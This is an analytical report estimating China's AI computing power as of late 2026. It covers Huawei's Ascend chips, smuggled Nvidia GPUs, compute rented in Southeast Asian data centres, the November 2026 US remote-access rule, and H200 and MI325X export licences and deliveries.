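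Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link up to 8,192 chips, but they will not all be able to communicate at full speed at once, because data between distant chips has to pass through shared links that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks good software could avoid much of this congestion by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well this works.

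Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. The chip shortage is pushing more Chinese developers onto Ascends, and the problems they report could help Huawei close the gap. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips, which suggests that large runs on them have become practical.

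The number of Chinese chips needed to match one American chip depends on the task. By Cunningham's estimates, one Nvidia GB300 does as much inference as about three Huawei Ascend 950DTs, although it has five times the arithmetic speed. For training a leading model, one GB300 is worth eight to ten Ascends, because the Ascends lose more time to slow communication and breakdowns.

Linking chips also doesn't increase the number available. McGuire calculates that, even on aggressive assumptions about production, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks. Totals in H100e are already based on every Ascend's full rated speed, and better networks and software can only bring actual performance closer to that. Even if the chips Huawei makes in 2026 ran at 100% of their rated speed and Nvidia's ran at 40%, Huawei's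 chips together would do less than a tenth as much arithmetic as Nvidia's.

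## How much do smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres add to China's total?

Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres probably more than double the computing power that Chinese companies can use. The middle estimates are that about 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 and that Chinese companies were renting about a million abroad in early 2026. They legally held about 1.37 million H100e in China at that time. The smuggling estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of two in either direction, and the rental estimate by a factor of about 1.7.

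### Why ownership counts miss them

Smuggled chips usually go first to a buyer outside China, so counts by owner include them in that buyer's total or under "other" owners. Rented chips are counted under the cloud company that owns them, even if a Chinese company uses all of them.

Epoch AI says in its FAQ on chip owners that its Chinese total excludes smuggled chips. But Epoch AI (2026) recorded in its changelog on 30 April that it had added an estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips. Adding 660,000 H100e to a newer Epoch AI total for China may therefore count the same chips twice. ChinaTalk's 1.37 million doesn't have this problem, because ChinaTalk lists smuggled chips separately.

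### Estimates of smuggled chips

| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, worked partly from advertisements and found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave quantities, listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs for whole servers and 400 for single cards. That implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers could have been advertising the same chips.

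ChinaTalk took CNAS's figure for 2024 and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025. It had raised that estimate by 30%, from 240,000, because of one large case that American prosecutors brought involving the server maker Supermicro.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods. One starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light. If every alleged chip had reached China, the total would be:

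282,000 ÷ 25% ≈ 1.13 million H100e

Epoch AI's median by this method is about half that, at 530,000, because Epoch AI allows for false allegations and chips that never arrived. The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI uses 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips a year each. It also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. With values near the middle of the ranges, the calculation is:

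75 sellers × 1,565 chips ÷ 82% ≈ 143,000 chips

That is very close to CNAS's 140,000, but Epoch AI took most of the ranges from CNAS, so the two estimates are not independent. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

Epoch AI averaged the results of the two methods to get its final estimate, giving more weight to the one based on court cases and investigations. The average has a narrower interval than either method alone. However, the two methods share some evidence, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat wider than the published interval.

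Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were the faster Blackwells. The Financial Times reported that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after model on the Chinese grey market that year.

### The largest documented cases

| Case | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment |
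| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Chips missing from its known sites |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Allegation |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | Allegation |
| A reseller called "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 | Allegation |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power in all the allegations Epoch AI collected, and neither is proven. The evidence is stronger in a smaller case, Hao Global, where a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

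US authorities arrested a Supermicro co-founder and two colleagues on 19 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that they diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, which would be about 29,000 H100e at the average price in the case. Other passages imply that more than half of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

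Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly shown that the other roughly 50,000 are in China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, values the imports at $4.6 billion and reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

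The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a government statement in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. If some of the missing GPUs are at a site Nvidia did not inspect, Chinese companies may still be using them as rented chips.

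Public records show very little of the trade directly. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities and institutes paid, $13.4 million would buy about 440 chips.

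National trade statistics suggest much larger volumes. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $17,700 per H100e, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e.

The gap could include ordinary servers, and customs offices often record the same trade differently. But the gap covers only one route, so the national total could plausibly be several times as large.

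### How a company can use chips it does not have

A Chinese company can rent chips from a cloud company abroad and use them over the internet, sending programs and data to the foreign data centre and getting the results back. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity on contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Until November 2026, American rules appeared to allow companies based in China to rent advanced chips in other countries. An October 2023 rule banned exports of these chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting. BIS had also advised that its export rules did not apply to selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

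Chinese companies appear able to use rented foreign chips for large training runs. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk argued in April that such training was probably not possible because data takes too long to travel to and from China. But distance from the engineers matters little, since the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre during training. A ChinaTalk reader who disagreed with its argument suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

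### Known sites and deals

| Site or deal | Country | H100e | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 280,000 | Unconfirmed, possibly ByteDance |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 | Unconfirmed |
| 15,000 B200s from a cloud company | Japan | 34,000 | Tencent |

Together these come to about 400,000 H100e, but only the Japanese deal has a named Chinese user. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for it in December 2025.

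The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity is a cluster that Oracle provides for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state that includes Nusajaya. DayOne's campus may hold that cluster, but this is unconfirmed. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer, so ByteDance is a plausible user of Batam too.

### Estimates of rented capacity

ChinaTalk's April estimate was 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up plausible ranges for known projects and allowed for undiscovered ones. It also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say.

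King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from reported deals. For the upper one, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and removed sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million. King then subtracted what the leading American developers use, which left 11 million, and reduced that to 9 million after looking more closely at the smaller owners. Chinese companies would have to rent every remaining chip to reach the upper figure, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to 670,000.

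Rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power by November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Their share was a third among chips suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips are in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk also gives a figure of about 1.2 million H100e, but it is unclear whether this covers only rented chips or all chips suitable for advanced training. If it covers only rented chips, China's total would be at least six million H100e, more than twice the April estimate. If it covers all chips suitable for advanced training, the rented part is only about 400,000 H100e. The April estimate is therefore easier to compare with other figures.

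ChinaTalk also cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

The think tank IFP forecast that rented chips would provide 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and 32% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. IFP made those forecasts before the United States restricted renting.

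### The American rule of November 2026

BIS announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

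The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At about 1,450 watts each, 760 H100s need 1.1 megawatts of IT power. Toyo Keizai's *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* reported that an S&P analyst also put the threshold at about one megawatt and said it would cover most data centres. The Nusajaya campus has nearly 370 times that much computing power.

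The rule applies to installed chips as well as new ones. Companies that already provide Chinese customers with more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until 17 February 2027. Data centres also need a licence to use the chips to train models for Chinese companies.

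Separately, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. American buyers are exempt from this requirement, but a company such as Oracle would still need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

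In principle, the rule covers most of the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent. The investment bank Natixis, citing IFP, says about two-thirds of their overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, which would be about 680,000 H100e based on ChinaTalk's April estimate. Natixis also estimates that 32% of all operating data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, or up to 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Those percentages include ordinary data centres, so they cannot be converted into a number of accelerators.

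The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how strictly it enforces the rule. BIS will decide each application individually and has published no criteria. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. ChinaTalk also reads the rule as excluding data centres in the United States, though it expects BIS to clarify this. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead.

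BIS also says the 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies could therefore face penalties for contracts they believed were legal.

According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry objected on 17 November and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. But a week later, the ministry extended its pause on a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The pause now runs until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a researcher at the ministry said China was being patient but could still act.

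### Low and high totals

The table adds Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and ChinaTalk's April rental estimate to the legal stock, using the bottom, middle and top of each range. All amounts are in millions of H100e.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal stock in China | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Smuggled | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Rented abroad | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.8 |
| Smuggled and rented together | 0.89 | 1.69 | 3.4 |
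| Chinese total | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Increase from smuggling | 21% | 48% | 117% |
| Increase from renting | 44% | 75% | 131% |
| Total increase | 65% | 123% | 248% |

The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are unlikely to both be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that the two sources together add between 1.1 and 2.9 million H100e to China's total.

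ChinaTalk separately estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and again got about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the legal stock leaves about 1.4 million for smuggled and rented chips, below the middle figure of 1.69 million. This is only a rough check, because the demand estimate relies heavily on guesswork.

In the middle case, Chinese companies could use computing power equal to about 15% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, compared with 7% from their legal stock alone. If the new rule ended all renting abroad, their total would fall by a third, from 3.1 to 2.0 million H100e.

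## How many chips could Chinese buyers obtain under American export licences?

By 11 May 2026, BIS had licensed American companies to sell 879,868 accelerators to Chinese buyers, equal to about 1.0 to 1.1 million H100e. Chinese companies have received far fewer. Nvidia had sold roughly 90,000 to 130,000 licensed chips by the end of October, judging by its revenue, and it stopped shipping them in November. Until then, China's import limits had restricted deliveries more than the American licences had.

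### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025. The US government then required Nvidia and AMD to get licences for some of the chips they sold there, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). In July the government let the companies resume sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reported. In August the two companies agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

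Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns. Nvidia had promised its Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips. Nvidia halted production and left thousands of finished dies unused at a packaging company, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 can do almost seven times as many calculations per second as the H20. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters reporting cited in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Nvidia hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February 2026, according to Business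 Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). At the end of February it still had no revenue from these sales.

### What the January rule requires

BIS set out the conditions in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before the rule, BIS started from a presumption that it would refuse any licence to sell such chips to China. It now reviews each application on its merits if the chip is below two limits: a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance, again speed times bits, comes to:

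H200: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

MI325X: 2,615 × 8 ≈ 20,900

B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

AMD's MI325X falls just within the limit, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are well above it. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse sales to a Chinese company's data centre in another country, such as Malaysia.

To qualify, the exporter must certify that:

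- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers
- its total exports of that chip to China will be no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States
- no military or blacklisted user will get the chips or remote access to them
- the buyer has procedures for screening its own customers and keeping the chips secure
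- an independent American laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves the country.

The laboratory confirms that the chip's speed, memory and connections match the licence application. It must have no financial stake in the sale, and it can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

The testing also lets the government collect its 25%. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and that export-control law forbids charging for licence applications. But TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so the exporter must bring them into the United States for testing before sending them to China. On 14 January the president imposed a 25% import tariff on such chips meant for customers abroad, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations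 Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

A court could still reject this arrangement, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* by IAPS, an American think tank. IAPS estimates that the charge could raise at most $6.75 billion, which matches 25% of the price of 900,000 chips at $30,000 each.

Some of the licence conditions are hard to check. For example, BIS cannot see chip factories' order books, so it has little way of knowing whether exports take capacity from American customers. The H200 uses the same TSMC process and packaging as Blackwell chips, and both were in short supply. Nvidia could mostly avoid taking capacity from American customers by selling the H200s it already had in stock.

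### How the ceiling becomes a number

The rule does not state a maximum number of chips. The figure of about 900,000 comes from CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), published the day after the rule took effect. CNAS started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and judged that about two million were H200s. It assumed that 85% had gone to American users. For the H200, the ceiling is then:

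2 million × 85% × 50% = 850,000 chips

AMD had sold far fewer MI325Xs, with the combined computing power of about 97,000 H200s:

97,000 × 85% × 50% ≈ 41,000 H200-equivalents

Together these come to about 890,000. One H200-equivalent is the same as one H100e.

The number of H200s sold is the least certain input, because CNAS had to infer it from the total for the Hopper generation. The ceiling for that chip would be about 640,000 if Nvidia had sold 1.5 million H200s, and about 1.06 million if it had sold 2.5 million.

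The 85% is also uncertain because it comes from the 2025 study of AI supercomputers, which had a small sample. Epoch AI's newer national shares put the United States at 80% of the computing power outside China (72 ÷ 90), which would lower the H200 ceiling to 800,000.

The ceiling can rise over time because it depends on all American sales from the chip's launch to the date of the application. IAPS expected it to rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off as American customers moved to newer chips. CNAS expected little change because it thought those customers had already moved. In March, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the ceiling at up to one million chips.

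The H100 and several AMD chips besides the MI325X also fall below the two performance limits. CNAS estimates that including all eligible chips would give a much higher ceiling of 2.3 million H200-equivalents. It expected BIS to license only the H200 and MI325X because only those two are also subject to the 25% tariff. CNAS adds that the ceiling is a policy that the administration can change or exceed.

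### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps licence records confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees it, released those for December 2025 to May 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 26%, on 21 applications, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*.

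The table combines the approvals listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) with one more from Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The records list the maker but not the model, so the table counts every Nvidia chip as an H200 and every AMD chip as an MI325X, which equals 1.32 H100e.

| Buyer | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Total chips | H100e |
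|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | 174,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | 174,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 | 124,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 | 99,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Others | Split unclear | Split unclear | 283,088 | 283,000–374,000 |
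| Total | | | 879,868 | 976,000–1,066,000 |

Kuaishou runs a video app, DiDi runs a ride-hailing service, and BYD makes electric cars. The online retailer JD.com is probably among the others, because press reports in May named it among about ten companies with approval. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported on 14 July that BIS had approved three more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

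The approved total is very close to CNAS's ceiling, but this is probably a coincidence, because the mix of chips is very different. By CNAS's method, AMD could export only about 31,000 MI325Xs, but BIS approved about 300,000 AMD chips for the buyers in the table alone. To export that many under the 50% ceiling, AMD would need to have shipped 600,000 chips in the United States, about eight times CNAS's figure for AMD's worldwide sales.

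There are several possible explanations. AMD may have sold far more MI325Xs than outsiders think, or some of the licences may be for the weaker MI308. BIS may also have approved more than the ceiling allows. The rule limits the number of chips exported, so AMD could hold licences for 300,000 and still comply if it shipped only a tenth of them. Nvidia's approvals raise no such problem, because even if all the chips for other buyers were H200s, the total would be about 580,000, well below 850,000.

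Committee chairman Brian Mast said that Nvidia's applications included two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called suspected smuggling fronts, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and links to sanctioned companies. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales through them.

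### Is the limit 75,000 or 100,000 chips per company?

In March 2026 the US government was considering a limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted. AMD's chips would have counted towards the same limit, according to *Washington Weighs 75,000-Chip Cap as H200 Saga Twists Again* (2026). Particle.news' *U.S. Weighs 75,000-Unit Cap on China AI Chips* noted that total exports could still have approached a million chips. In August the Financial Times put the limit at 100,000, but no other source had reported the change, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

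The licence records support a limit of 75,000 chips per approval. Seven of the ten approvals in the table are for exactly that number, and none is larger. AMD's chips did not count towards Nvidia's limit. ByteDance and Tencent were each approved for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and, through subsidiaries, another 75,000 from AMD, or 150,000 in total. The 100,000 figure doesn't match any approval. DiDi's two approvals add up to 99,780, but this may be chance. BIS could also have raised the limit after May.

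### What happened to the other requests

BIS had not approved the remaining 2.56 million chips. The largest known group is more than 1.1 million accelerators that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. HeadTopics reports that BIS refused those applications, as one would expect under the January rule for Chinese companies' sites abroad. BIS approved about 38% of the other chips requested.

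Alibaba was approved to buy 75,000 of the about 950,000 chips it requested, the smallest share among companies whose requests are known. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent, Baidu and BYD were approved for all the chips they requested. Some of Alibaba's 950,000 may also be included in the Southeast Asian request, so adding the two figures could count the same chips twice.

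The approval rate is a poor measure of how strict BIS was, because each applicant requested the amount it thought was worth asking for. Tencent's requests were no larger than the limit, so it may have known the limit when it applied.

### Beijing's limits

BIS records of 11 May list every approved order as "Approved, not shipped". By then China had been restricting imports for four months. In January, Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". About two weeks later, Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 between them, but in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exporters had shipped "very few".

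Beijing wants Chinese developers to have enough Nvidia chips to train competitive models, but it also wants to protect demand for Huawei's chips. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy a limited number of Nvidia chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to prioritise Chinese chips for inference.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. China's economic planning agency approves each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. That is only 13% of an American licence for 75,000, but it is enough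 for a serious training run, since DeepSeek used about a fifth as many H800s for its V3 model.

Reports in August differed on where the chips were. The Next Web suggested that they might all have stayed in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland. Tom's Hardware said that the 10,000 were on the mainland and that each company had to keep the rest of its licensed chips off the mainland. Reuters reported in November that China had let some of the chips into the country, which supports the Tom's Hardware account.

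Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that another 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to bring them into the mainland. American export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips would already have needed an American licence. Engineers on the mainland could use chips in Hong Kong remotely, but only after they were installed in a data centre.

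Prices in mainland China suggest that few H200s were reaching buyers there. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight. By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, three times the price a year earlier. A server includes more than the chips, but the other components explain only a small part of the difference.

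### How many did Nvidia sell?

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It has not said how many chips that was. At the price of about $27,000 that Reuters reported in December 2025, the number would be:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

The price may have changed since then, and it is unclear whether Nvidia counts its revenue before or after the 25% charge. The table shows how much these assumptions affect the estimate.

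| Assumption | Revenue per chip | Chips sold in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price, before the 25% charge | $27,000 | 89,000 |
| Reported price, after the 25% charge | $20,250 | 119,000 |
| Price 50% higher | $40,500 | 59,000 |

The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was therefore about $109 billion. In the previous quarter, licensed sales to China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue. That revenue was probably below $109 billion, so the sales were at most about $1.1 billion, or 40,000 chips at $27,000 each. Nvidia therefore sold between 89,000 and 130,000 chips to China under licence over the two quarters.

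That fits the reports of deliveries to the mainland. If five companies each received 10,000 chips, that would be 50,000 in total, and the remaining chips could be in Hong Kong or with smaller buyers.

If Nvidia had already sold the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the $2.4 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter would be too low. At $27,000 each, the chips would have brought in $16.2 billion, almost seven times as much. To match the reported revenue, they would have had to sell for $4,000 each.

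The most likely explanation is that Nvidia had not yet sold most of the chips in Hong Kong. It had about 700,000 H200s in stock in December 2025 and reportedly about 500,000 in August 2026. Nvidia records revenue only when it hands chips over to a customer, so it could have moved much of that stock to Hong Kong without recording any.

The figure of 600,000 may also be too high. It is slightly more than the maximum of about 580,000 H200s that BIS had licensed by May, though later approvals could make up the difference. Given Kessler's statement in July, nearly all the chips would have had to reach Hong Kong in the following four months. Nvidia described its shipments under the licences as "limited". Nvidia's revenue is therefore the better guide to how many licensed chips Chinese companies have bought.

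In the same results, customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue, according to Inquisitr, which would be at least $10 billion. More than three-quarters of that money was for products other than the H200. Dividing the full amount by the price of an H200 would give about 385,000 chips, which would overstate the number sold.

### The position in December 2026

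On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason. The day before, BIS had announced its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, but it did not ban licensed H200 sales. Chinese buyers can therefore no longer get H200s from Nvidia, even for orders that BIS has approved.

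The halt does not cover AMD, which makes at least a third of the licensed chips. AMD has not said how many MI325Xs it has shipped, if any, only that it complies with American export rules.

Chinese companies have also ordered large numbers of a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or about $11,700 each. American rules require a licence for data-centre chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. If the cards are below that limit, each has at most 30% of an H100's arithmetic speed:

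4,800 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 0.30 H100e

3 million × 0.30 ≈ 900,000 H100e

The order could therefore provide almost as much processing power as all the chips BIS had licensed by May. This is an upper limit, because the cards may be slower than the rules allow, Nvidia still has to make and deliver them, and Beijing could restrict their import as it did with the H20 and H200.

Congress is still examining how BIS set the licence conditions. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told lawmakers on 2 December that the Commerce Department had shown the company its proposed conditions early in the year. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others for comments and passed their comments on to the government, according to a committee summary reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether the department changed the conditions in response.

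Mast introduced the main bill on the subject, the AI Overwatch Act, in December 2025. It would require the government to notify Congress before allowing sales of any chip at least as capable as the H20 to China and other adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Congress would then have 30 days to consider the sale and could block it. The bill would cover the H200 and MI325X, and might cover the RTX Pro cards, depending on how it measured capability.

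The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). In June Mast also proposed an amendment that would write controls on advanced chips into the main export-control law (House Rules Committee, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act had still not become law in late November.

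## How would licensed chips change the comparison between China and the United States?

If Nvidia and AMD delivered every accelerator that BIS had approved by May 2026, China would gain about 1.0 to 1.1 million H100e. That is slightly more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026, and about 70% of what Colossus 2 has today. In mid-2026 the United States had about 22 million H100e and China about three million, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Delivering all the approved chips would lower the ratio to between five and six to one. The H200s that have reached the mainland so far hardly change the ratio.

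### Four cases

The table shows each case as a share of the largest American site, of the fleets American developers were using at the end of 2025, and of Huawei's expected output for 2026 (880,000 H100e).

| Case | Chips | H100e | Colossus 2 | OpenAI | Five developers | Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that reached the mainland | 20,000–50,000 | 20,000–50,000 | 1–3% | 1–3% | Under 1% | 2–6% |
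| Hong Kong stock released | 600,000 | 600,000 | 41% | 34% | 10% | 68% |
| Every approved chip delivered | 879,868 | 0.98–1.07 million | 66–72% | 56–61% | 16–17% | 111–121% |
| Every requested chip delivered | 3,444,160 | 3.5–4.5 million | 2.4–3.0 times | 2.0–2.6 times | 58–73% | 4.0–5.1 times |

The ranges in the last two rows count all of AMD's chips as MI325Xs. Where a chip's maker is unknown, the low end counts it as an H200 and the high end as an MI325X. The totals would be lower if some of AMD's licences were for the weaker MI308. The cases overlap, so they cannot be added together.

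The first row assumes that between two and five companies received 10,000 H200s each. CNA reports that small quantities also arrived through intermediaries.

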